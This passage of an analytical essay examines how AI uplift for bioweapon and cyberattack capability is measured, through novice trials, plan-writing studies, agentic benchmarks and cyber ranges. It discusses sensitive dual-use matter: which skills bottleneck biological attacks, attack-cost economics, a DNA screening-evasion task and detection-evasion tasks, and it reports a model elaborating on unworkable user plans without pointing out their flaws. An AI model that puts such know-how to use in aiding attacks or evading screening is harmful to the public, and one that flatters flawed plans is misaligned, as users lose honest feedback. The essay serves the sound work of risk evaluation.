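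But most of those students had teachers, so their success is compatible with the view that biology depends on apprenticeship. The Active Site trial is a better test because its participants had no one to teach them. The table compares the estimates on the spectrum with Hong and colleagues' results for people who had only the internet.

| Skill | Time to learn, as estimated by Jia and colleagues | Result for the internet group |
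|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Half passed the pipetting test within about three days, and 78% by the end |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Half kept cells alive through three moves by day 45 |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | No separate measurement |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Trial too short to tell |
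| Diagnosing undocumented failures | Years | Trial too short to tell |

The first two rows fit the estimates well, and pipetting took less time than Jia and colleagues allow for people without supervision. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get pipetting to work. In the trial, successful participants without models typically needed eight attempts at the test, and those with models needed five. The test used a dye, which tolerates mistakes much better than a fragile molecule does.

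Growing cells leaves less room for error than working with dye. Keeping them alive requires sterile technique and the ability to judge their condition, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet 55.3% of the internet group managed it. Hong and colleagues say this was much higher than anticipated and challenges the assumption that tacit knowledge would make the task difficult. But they had assumed 53% when planning the study, so the result is surprising mainly compared with what the literature on tacit knowledge would suggest.

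Another finding on cell culture suggests that manual skill was not the main limit. Participants who started with more biology experience were not clearly more successful, as they should have been if manual skill were what mattered most. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had nearly twice the odds of success. But all the participants were close to beginners, so they differed too little in experience to test this properly.

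Jia and colleagues go further than these results support when they write, in the passage Turner quotes, that history shows novice bioweaponeers are not bottlenecked by lab skills. Seventeen people with models failed at cloning despite having the right pieces and the right method. Among those who had learned to grow cells, only 14 of the 53 with models and nine of the 42 without produced enough virus. Poor technique may have caused many of these failures, although choosing the wrong materials or running out of time could have caused some.

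The essay and the recount also share an author, Nelly Mak, and both come at least partly from SecureBio, so neither independently supports the other. The counts from the notebooks are better evidence than the general argument, because another team could repeat them.

The two sides disagree partly because they are thinking about different projects. Making a weapon on an industrial scale at Stepnogorsk took the coordinated judgment of many specialists. Jia and colleagues consider the simplest ways for a novice to cause harm, where small amounts and crude technique may be enough. A factory's years of difficulty are therefore weak evidence of how fast one person can learn to grow cells.

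Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, took a position between the two, arguing that physical skill is important but that people may overstate it as a barrier. Later evidence from the trial fits their view best. Most novices learned the basic movements within weeks and without a teacher, but more than half of those who made every right choice in cloning still did not finish.

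### Recording where each person fails

Rodriguez and colleagues could do their recount because participants kept notebooks and the researchers saved their conversations. The original list of steps was less useful because it recorded what people asked for, and they faced no penalty for asking for too much. A later trial should record what each person uses in every attempt and what advice they received beforehand.

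Righetti asked in the METR essay how researchers could go through hundreds of pages of conversations to notice where models gave wrong advice. Researchers can reduce the work by starting, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, with steps that have a known right answer. They, or a program, can then search each conversation for the correct pieces of DNA without judging every sentence.

Evaluators can also turn such a step into a written or computational test. They can give a model the 17 sequences and the two target rings and check whether it identifies the right pieces. Running this test before the trial would have shown how often the 2025 models chose wrongly. Giving the same test to novices who have a model but do no bench work would show how often they get the right answer. If they reliably do and people in the laboratory still fail, the remaining problem is the physical work or troubleshooting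 it.

A trial could measure the effect of the choice directly by giving a random half of the participants the correct pieces and method. If bench skill is the bottleneck, this help will change little. If the choice matters as much as the recount suggests, cloning success among people with 2025 models could rise from 16% to as much as 32%. With about 85 people in each half, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large, using the same kind of one-sided test as Active Site.

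The reverse experiment needs even fewer novices. An experienced technician could follow a failed participant's written plan exactly. If the technician succeeds, the participant's technique was at fault. If the technician also fails, the fault is probably in the plan, and the saved conversations would show whether that fault came from the model.

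## How are planning and multi-step work tested?

"Planning" covers both producing a sound plan and carrying out a long chain of steps while noticing and repairing errors. A test in which a technician follows a written plan exactly measures only the plan. In an ordinary project, people also have to respond when the plan stops working.

For the student growing cells, a good plan would include freezing some as a reserve. If a delivery comes four days late and a dish turns cloudy, the student has to decide whether to use the reserve or start again. How well the student planned may not predict how well they handle these problems.

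Fixed questions test neither planning nor multi-step work. Each question describes a situation and asks for one decision, and the next starts afresh, so an early mistake loses one mark instead of ruining the later steps. The test never shows the model what its answer would have led to. Plans are also hard to mark, because there may be many good ones. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best possible experiment is hard to do and also hard to check.

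Evaluators use agentic tasks and plan-writing studies. A separate program usually scores the agentic tasks. In plan-writing studies, people draft a plan with or without a model's help, and experts score it.

### Plans that experts score

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* was one of two early plan-writing studies published in 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had teams play attackers and plan a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts judged how workable the plans were, and their ratings of the two groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

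OpenAI tested GPT-4 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and gave half of each group the model as well as the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant.

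A study that compares 25 people with 25 others can easily miss a real effect. It has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.79

Both studies also used models from 2023, so they say little about current ones.

Anthropic has since run harder plan-writing trials on several of its models, and its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares three of them. Biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored each procedure out of 96 and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards.

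| Who wrote the procedure | Number of procedures | Days allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone, with software tools | 5 | Not applicable | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than a control group of six who had only the internet. People who used Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than those who used the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over an extra day, which may explain the difference, but it may also be due to chance. With groups of about ten, a gap of one or two failures is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

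Mythos Preview did about as well alone as the biologists did with it. Five runs are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that these biologists caught few of the model's fatal errors. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study also gained little from checking a model's answers.

Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would count as notable. The best single procedure written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete procedure.

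In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophe caused by a biological agent. Outside experts judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They found that the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without pointing out its flaws. More than a dozen specialists who tried the model found the same fault, and also found that it tended to suggest over-complicated approaches. Their median rating of its help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time.

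OpenAI has found a related weakness in a newer model. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two pandemic experts who judged that GPT-6.2 Astra struggles to combine known biological ideas into new threats. These models seem better at filling in a plan than at choosing one. This weakness would matter less to an attacker who copies a published method than to one who needs an original idea.

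Plan-writing studies depend on expert judges, who are scarce and expensive. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, agrees that the model probably does not reach the company's higher risk threshold. But it objects that this conclusion relies on subjective evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. Grading plans against a list of critical failures reduces this problem, because graders are more likely to agree on whether a procedure omits a necessary step than on whether it looks feasible.

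### Why a better plan may still fail

Suppose that a procedure can go wrong at 18 points, that each is equally likely to be wrong, and that the errors are independent. An average of *m* critical failures then means that the chance of a procedure with none is

(1 − *m*/18)¹⁸

| Average critical failures | Chance that any one point is right | Chance that all 18 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | 63% | 0.03% |
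| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 76% | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's level for notable performance) | 90% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 49% |

Under these assumptions, a flawless procedure is 27 times as likely with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, but the chance is still below 1%. Reducing the average number of failures by one makes a much bigger practical difference when few are left. Steady improvement in models' average scores could therefore cause a sudden rise in the number of usable plans.

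The errors are probably not independent, because someone who understands the work well will tend to get many points right. Flawless procedures may therefore be more common than the table suggests, but none of the 12 people with Mythos Preview wrote one.

A small error can also make the whole task fail. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) describes a RAND test in which eight models designed short pieces of DNA for a machine to make. Models released before GPT-5 consistently overlooked one requirement, so their pieces would not have joined together. A few lines of code would have fixed the mistake. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all met the requirement.

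In practice, a fatal error ends a project only if nobody finds and repairs it. If a plan has four such errors, each attempt takes six weeks, and each failure comes from one of them, an attacker who diagnoses every failure succeeds on the fifth attempt, after 30 weeks. An attacker who diagnoses only half of the failures needs nine attempts on average, or just over a year. Righetti estimates that few plotters would last that long.

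A plan-writing study cannot show which of these two attackers a participant would be, because nobody carries out the plan. According to Anthropic, there would be a significant gap between writing even a perfect-scoring procedure and carrying it out, since the work is difficult for experts too.

### Tasks that a model carries out itself

Agentic tasks let evaluators watch a model act on its own plan. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), short for Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, presented three for biology. In one, the model designs pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. In another, it programs a laboratory robot to join them. The third is a screening-evasion task. Such tasks test whether a model could get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Zhang and colleagues gave the same benchmark to novices.

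The robot task has four stages:

1. The model receives written instructions that describe the robot, the materials and the position of each material.
2. It gets tools. It can run code, search the web, read the supplier's manual and try out its program in a simulator.
3. It submits a finished program in a fixed format.
4. Another program marks the submission. It checks, for example, whether the code runs, whether the volumes are right and whether the robot heats the mixture correctly.

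The simulator makes this a test of recovering from errors as well as planning. If the program crashes, the model can read the error message, change the code and try again. But a program that uses the wrong volume may run without an error message, so the model has to find that mistake itself.

Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they recruited biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total on the three tasks. A perfect score is 1, and refusals do not count.

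| Who did the task | Designing DNA pieces | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (refused 52%) | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (refused 50%) | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused 58%) | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (refused 28%) | 0.73 (refused 10%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
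| Human experts, average | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Every model beat the average expert on both tasks, but few experts scored near the average. The published mean, standard error and percentiles for the DNA task are consistent with seven of the 12 experts scoring zero, four scoring 0.75 and one getting full marks. If so, the five who scored above zero averaged 0.80, higher than half the models scored.

Some of the zeros may reflect trouble with programming. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biologists would normally design DNA pieces with a ready-made tool or by hand, and that several submissions contained coding errors. The experts also worked from an earlier version of the instructions, which gave more hints, and the robot set-up changed slightly afterwards. The comparison shows that models are better than many biologists at doing biology by writing code, but an attacker with a biologist's training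 could use the ready-made tool instead.

Partial credit also makes the scores harder to interpret. A robot program that loads the right equipment but moves the wrong volumes earns some marks, even though it might assemble nothing. A model can therefore score high on agentic tasks while plans written with its help contain fatal errors. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, both above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80, but people who used the same model wrote procedures with more than four critical failures on average.

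### Checking the robot code in a laboratory

A simulator can accept a program that fails on a real machine, so Liu and colleagues tried the robot task in a wet lab with OpenAI's o4-mini-high and another robot from the same maker. A human assistant gave the model the supplier's instructions and webcam photographs of the robot's work surface, and told it where the materials were. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program.

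The assistant ran each program unchanged. When the robot's software rejected one, the assistant passed the error message to the model, which consistently fixed the problem in one revision. Most errors concerned exact equipment names or commands for the robot's gripper. The researchers confirmed by sequencing that all three experiments produced the right DNA.

The model did better here than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model did not always check its work thoroughly in the simulator, whereas here the assistant kept returning errors to it until the program ran. The assistant therefore supplied some of the persistence that the agentic task is meant to test. A novice could do the same, since passing on an error message requires no knowledge of biology.

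Three attempts are a small sample. If the true success rate were only 37%, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty. The assistant also worked with a commercial kit in a functioning lab, so the experiments did not test whether a model could help someone set up a lab.

### Longer chains of steps

A task that takes an expert five hours is short compared with months of laboratory work. Recovering from errors matters more when a project has many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the project. If the model notices and repairs four out of five errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 99%.

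| Number of steps | Chance of finishing without repairs | Chance of finishing with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

The two models would look fairly similar in a five-step test, but the one that repairs its errors would be nearly eight times as likely to finish a fifty-step project.

ReproBAIT is a longer test from SecureBio in which an agent reads the paper about an AI tool for biology and has to rebuild the tool independently. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' published performance on average. In December 2026, SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards recovered between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task. A figure above 100% means that the rebuilt tool worked better than the published one, so the original's performance is no longer a useful ceiling for that task.

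Rebuilding software suits an AI agent well because the agent quickly learns whether its code works and loses little when a run fails. Someone growing cells may wait days to learn that a step went wrong, and may also lose the material. A high score on ReproBAIT is therefore good evidence of persistence at a computer but weaker evidence of persistence in a lab.

ABLE, another SecureBio test, follows the steps of protein design: finding a known structure, generating new sequences and checking the designs. GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed every other model on each task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning steps. Its results are therefore much better evidence of its ability to carry out a design plan than of its ability to draw one up. Such designs can also be made and tested in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026,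 reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by its general models bind to five different targets.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND (2026) tested an earlier step, choosing the right tool. They asked agents based on seven models which specialised biology program would do a given job. Many scored around 80% when the question stated the job plainly, but all did worse when they had to work out the job from a scenario. Refusals do not explain the drop, because even models that answered nearly every question did worse. The scenario questions test part of planning because the agent must recognise that a project needs a tool, beyond the quiz-like knowledge of what the tool does.

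Lee and colleagues then had the agents operate two of the programs. Most agents could do this, but not every time, and they often failed because they mishandled data or worked poorly without supervision. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. This is slightly reassuring about the risk from trained attackers, who may not know which parts of their expertise an agent needs.

The money and time that evaluators allow also affect how far an agent gets. In one of Anthropic's sequence-design tasks, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The outside critique of that assessment estimated that human participants had two to ten times the resources. A poor result on a small budget is weak evidence for ruling out a dangerous capability, because an attacker might let the agent run for longer.

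Of these tests, the closest to a whole laboratory project is a simulation. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by Turner, Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check the results. In a real lab, the work would take several weeks. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, and got no further guidance once a run had started. Cyber ranges, which are practice networks for testing attacks, test computer intrusions in a similar way.

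The simulation tests both planning and recovery, but only recovery from the kinds of failure its designers included. It also assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility, so it fits a threat model with a capable organisation better than one with an individual working in a garage. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a concerning result. Under the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, a developer would state one in advance. Without a threshold, the test can track progress from model to model, but no score leads to a decision.

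### Do robots turn a problem of skill into a problem of planning?

If a robot can do the pipetting, an attacker needs good instructions rather than manual skill, and models are increasingly able to write those instructions. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) provides some evidence on how far robots and model-written instructions can replace manual skill.

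OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, asked GPT-5 to improve a routine way of joining DNA and getting it into bacteria. The model proposed eight to ten variations in each round, scientists carried them out, and the best results went into the next round's prompt. The scientists gave the model no advice. From the same amount of DNA, the final procedure produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard one.

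The model's planning over several rounds accounted for the smaller part of this gain. Five rounds of work on the joining reaction improved it 2.6 times. A separate single round of 13 ideas for getting DNA into the bacteria produced a 36-fold improvement, mostly through a simple change in how people handled the cells. Many variations that looked promising in the first tests did less well when the scientists repeated them. The first tests measured each variation only once, so some of the promising results were probably due to chance. An agent that plans its next round from such results can spend weeks going in the wrong direction.

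In part of the study, a robot carried out the lab procedures instead of the scientists. It turned procedures written in plain English into movements, and ran both the standard procedure and an improved one from the first round. The improved procedure produced 2.39 times as many bacterial colonies as the standard one when scientists ran it, and 2.13 times as many when the robot did. But the robot got only about a tenth as many colonies as the scientists did with the same procedures. OpenAI suggests that the robot needs better liquid handling and temperature control, and has yet to reproduce some finer points of handling cells.

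The robot was thus good enough to show which plan was better, although it carried out both much worse than a person would. How much a tenfold loss matters depends on how much the step normally produces. If a scientist would get 500 colonies and needs one, the robot's 50 are plenty. If a scientist would get only three on average, the robot would average 0.3 and get at least one in about a quarter of attempts. Automation would therefore remove the skill barrier for easy steps first and leave it in place for steps that barely work even for experts.

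Larger automated laboratories need even less manual work. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes experiments by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which people mostly prepared materials and loaded and unloaded the machines. Before the robots started, software checked that each of GPT-5's designs made scientific sense and that the equipment could run it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. This check could catch some of the fatal errors that a novice would miss.

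Using Ginkgo's laboratory would remove the skill barrier for an attacker but create a risk of detection, because Ginkgo can see what its customers ask it to do. Buying a robot avoids that risk, and the one in ABC-Bench is a low-cost model. But its owner still has to obtain the materials, load them correctly and notice when the machine is dripping.

The remaining manual work is easier than pipetting by hand, but nobody seems to have measured how much easier for a beginner. A trial could give all novices the same AI model and give a random half a low-cost robot as well. If the half with robots succeeded much more often at a task like cloning, scores on agentic robot tasks would be evidence about practical skill as well as planning.

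## Does the same matching work for cyberattacks?

Someone who breaks into a computer network does most of the work by typing commands and reading the output. An AI agent can do both, so it doesn't need a wet lab or a robot to carry out an attack. The attacker still has to overcome missing information, undiagnosed failures, a lack of technical skill and poor planning. In biology, a model mostly helps a person overcome these barriers, but in a cyberattack it can overcome them itself.

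### Choosing tests by what an attack costs

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) sets out a way of choosing tests that starts from real attacks. The company's researchers thought that evaluations at the time failed to cover all the phases of an attack systematically and gave defenders little to act on. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect real attacks.
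2. Reduce them to typical chains. A chain lists the stages of an attack in order, from studying the target to, for example, stealing its data. The researchers built on two established descriptions of how attackers work, Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain and MITRE ATT&CK.
3. Find the stages that cost attackers the most.
4. Build challenges for those stages and give them to the model.

The third step is to find the bottleneck by measuring the effort each stage takes. Suppose that breaking into a company takes a skilled person 100 hours: 10 to study the target, 60 to find and exploit a flaw, 20 to move through the network and 10 to copy the data. A model that does all of the first stage saves 10 hours, while one that halves the time needed for the second saves 30. An attacker with 1,000 hours could attack 10 companies without a model, 11 with the first model and 14 with the second.

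The total cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its steps, while the chance that it succeeds is the product of the chances of getting past each barrier. Cost and the chance of success matter in either field, but cost matters more when an attacker can cheaply try again or move on to another target, as is often possible with computers.

The longest stage changes as models improve. If a model cut the second stage from 60 hours to 6, moving through the network would become the longest, at 20 of the remaining 46 hours. Evaluators then have to repeat the third step and build new challenges.

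### From quizzes to simulated networks

Cyber evaluators use four main formats, two of which test technical skill.

| Barrier | Format | What the model has to do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Security quiz | Answer questions about computer security | Whether the model can use what it knows |
| Lack of technical skill | Capture-the-flag puzzle | Break into a small system and find a hidden token, the "flag" | Choosing a target, and not knowing whether it has a flaw |
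| Lack of technical skill | Vulnerability task | Find or exploit a flaw in real software | Most of what an attacker does before and after |
| Poor planning | Cyber range | Attack a simulated network from start to finish | Often active defenders, and the size of a real company's network |

The table has no row for undiagnosed failures because the other formats already test whether a model can diagnose them. A written troubleshooting task in biology has to describe the failure to the model, whereas in a capture-the-flag puzzle the model encounters the error message or crash directly and has to work out what went wrong before it can continue.

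Quizzes matter least for cyberattacks, because an evaluator can give a model a system to break into instead of asking whether it knows how. More than half of WMDP's questions are about cybersecurity, but OpenAI doesn't list a quiz among the tests behind its cyber ratings.

Capture-the-flag puzzles have become saturated too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on 63 puzzles that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. In September, OpenAI retired these puzzles along with CVE-Bench, a test that uses known flaws in real web applications.

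Vulnerability tasks can test finding a flaw separately from writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the victim would not allow. A capture-the-flag score combines the two skills. SEC-Bench Pro has 183 tasks on finding flaws. ExploitGym has 869 tasks in which the model must write a working exploit from a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, so the test can still show improvement.

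### Why a range can separate models that puzzles cannot

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on both puzzles and cyber ranges. On expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 85% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95%, with overlapping margins of error. The gap was much wider on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in seven.

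A small difference in reliability is enough to produce a gap like that. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, the chance of getting each one right would be the 32nd root of the completion rate:

GPT-5.5: 0.2^(1/32) ≈ 95.1%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.7^(1/32) ≈ 98.9%

A test of single steps would need hundreds of tasks to measure this difference well, but a range magnifies it. With only ten attempts per model, though, GPT-5.6 Sol would lead by this much by chance about 3% or 4% of the time even if the two models were equally good.

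Results on another range, Doing Life, suggest that real steps are not equally hard. The range has 23 steps and some extra protection, including antivirus software on every machine. GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 in three of ten attempts but never finished. If it had got each step right 98.9% of the time, the chance of all three runs failing so close to the end would have been about one in 100,000. A particular obstacle near the end, or a limit on time or computing, is a much better explanation than ordinary unreliability. As with the novices who failed at cloning, evaluators can learn more from where the runs stopped than from the overall result.

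The AI Security Institute concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security (no active defences, little monitoring and slow responses), once it was inside and someone had told it to attack. The institute also noted that its test networks were smaller and simpler than real company networks.

### From finding flaws to using them

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for dangerous cyber ability. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations on a large scale. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

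- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real-world systems and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity and without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI first rated a model High in February 2026. In July, it rated GPT-5.6 Sol High but below Critical, mainly because of an internal test called VulnLMP. In campaigns lasting several days, the model searched for unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. It found credible flaws and built parts of exploits, but never a complete one. OpenAI identified the main bottleneck as judgment in developing exploits. The model could search widely enough, but was not good enough at deciding which leads to pursue further or at turning a crash into something an attacker could control.

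That bottleneck did not last long. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. On 1 September, less than eight weeks after the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating.

The strongest evidence for the change came from laboratory tests that OpenAI's own security experts ran on real software. The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit in 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked the model to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a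 well-protected operating system, the model went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

These tests require a model to choose which leads to follow and how to turn a flaw into control of the machine, the same choices that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed at. The two models did not take exactly the same test, because OpenAI retired VulnLMP in favour of the expert-led tests and other benchmarks. But a change of format is unlikely to explain complete exploits against current software.

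Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in a browser component, is weaker evidence because the model may have seen some of these flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported.

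The security company Irregular tested both models independently, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes large gains. The table combines Irregular's results with two of OpenAI's own tests.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Working out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Breaking software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
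| FrontierCyber | Attacking current software and devices with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carrying out attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion tasks in the Atomic Challenges | Avoiding detection or security controls | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber's difficulty levels are predictions, and they are not very accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the tasks labelled Hard and 14% of those labelled Easy. Its overall score also depends on the version of the test. It had solved 19 of 197 tasks (10%) in the July system card, compared with 34 of 226 (15%) in September. A score on this benchmark therefore means little without another model's score on the same version.

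Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI reported success against a hardened browser and operating system. The difference may come from the choice of targets or from the effort put into the tests. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 additional agents, while Irregular kept the model off the public internet. If effort explains the difference, the failed attacks in Irregular's tests are only weak evidence that the model can't breach fully hardened targets.

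It is also unclear how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's published account of the expert-led tests covers one browser and one operating system, although Irregular's tests and the others add more software. The Critical rating requires some judgment about how far these successes generalise. It is sensible for a company to make that judgment before release, since underrating such a model could lead to serious harm.

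### A network with no planted way in

The AI Security Institute's newest range, Zero Energy, is closer to OpenAI's second condition. A puzzle writer has to plant a flaw, and earlier ranges included a route that the designers knew would work. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network whose security design had passed a review, with no route planted on purpose, so the model has to find out whether there is a way in.

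Results came out on 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs:

| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs; an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs |

Twelve successes out of 12 do not prove that a model would always succeed, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a one in 20 chance of achieving that result. Only eight months earlier, in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a much less protected network, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

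Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports two limits on its result. A mistake in setting up the range gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The evaluators had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what the public version can do.

The absence of a security team matters because noisy behaviour that goes unnoticed on an unwatched network could end an attack within minutes on a watched one. Results on Irregular's evasion tasks suggest that avoiding detection may be the new bottleneck. GPT-5.5 scored 54% on these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56% in one round of testing and 51% in the next, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, although Astra reached 100% on the other two kinds of task in the same suite.

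These task sets are small, so a few unusually hard tasks could keep every model's score at about half. A better test would put a security team on the range in a random half of the runs. If the success rate fell sharply in those runs, evasion would be the barrier to track, and defenders would know that monitoring still worked.

OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in their November system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

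### Would attackers use it?

A model's success on a cyber range shows that it could carry out an attack, but not that anyone would use it for one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argued that evaluators had focused on ability and neglected two other parts of the risk: whether attackers would adopt a model and how much harm they could do with it.

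Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied this argument to language models that act as assistants on cybersecurity tasks. The leading models of the time usually complied with requests but gave only moderately accurate help. They judged the risk from this use to be moderate, because it gave attackers few practical advantages and had limited potential for harm. They recommended modelling attackers' behaviour more realistically, working more closely with industry and using economic measures in evaluations.

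Their finding on accuracy is out of date because it describes assistants from early 2025, not agents that attack networks on their own. The argument about adoption holds up better. An attacker who can already get in with a stolen password has little use for a model that discovers unknown flaws, even if it scores well on tests. The attacker's bottleneck may be turning access into money or avoiding arrest, and neither puzzles nor ranges test for that.

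The economic measures they asked for are becoming available. Thesis9 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A skilled person's time for the same work would cost far more. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

A low price could change who attacks and which victims are worth attacking. Suppose that breaking into a small firm earns a criminal $500 on average. An attack that took $5,000 of skilled labour per attempt would lose money. If each attempt cost $50, the attack would be profitable even if only one in five succeeded, since the expected return would be $100 per attempt. Capability tests that also report costs can support this kind of estimate, though they don't show how many criminals would obtain a model without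 safeguards.

### What carries over from biology

Cyber tests share two weaknesses with written biology tests: they use planted faults, and they use published material that a model may remember. Evaluators in both fields have responded by using unpublished material and problems that nobody planted.

The largest difference is that a cyberattack test can come closer to the real act than a biology test can. An agent that writes a working exploit for the official release of a browser has done the actual work, and a program can confirm the result within minutes. Designing DNA on a computer completes only the part of a biology project that requires no lab work.

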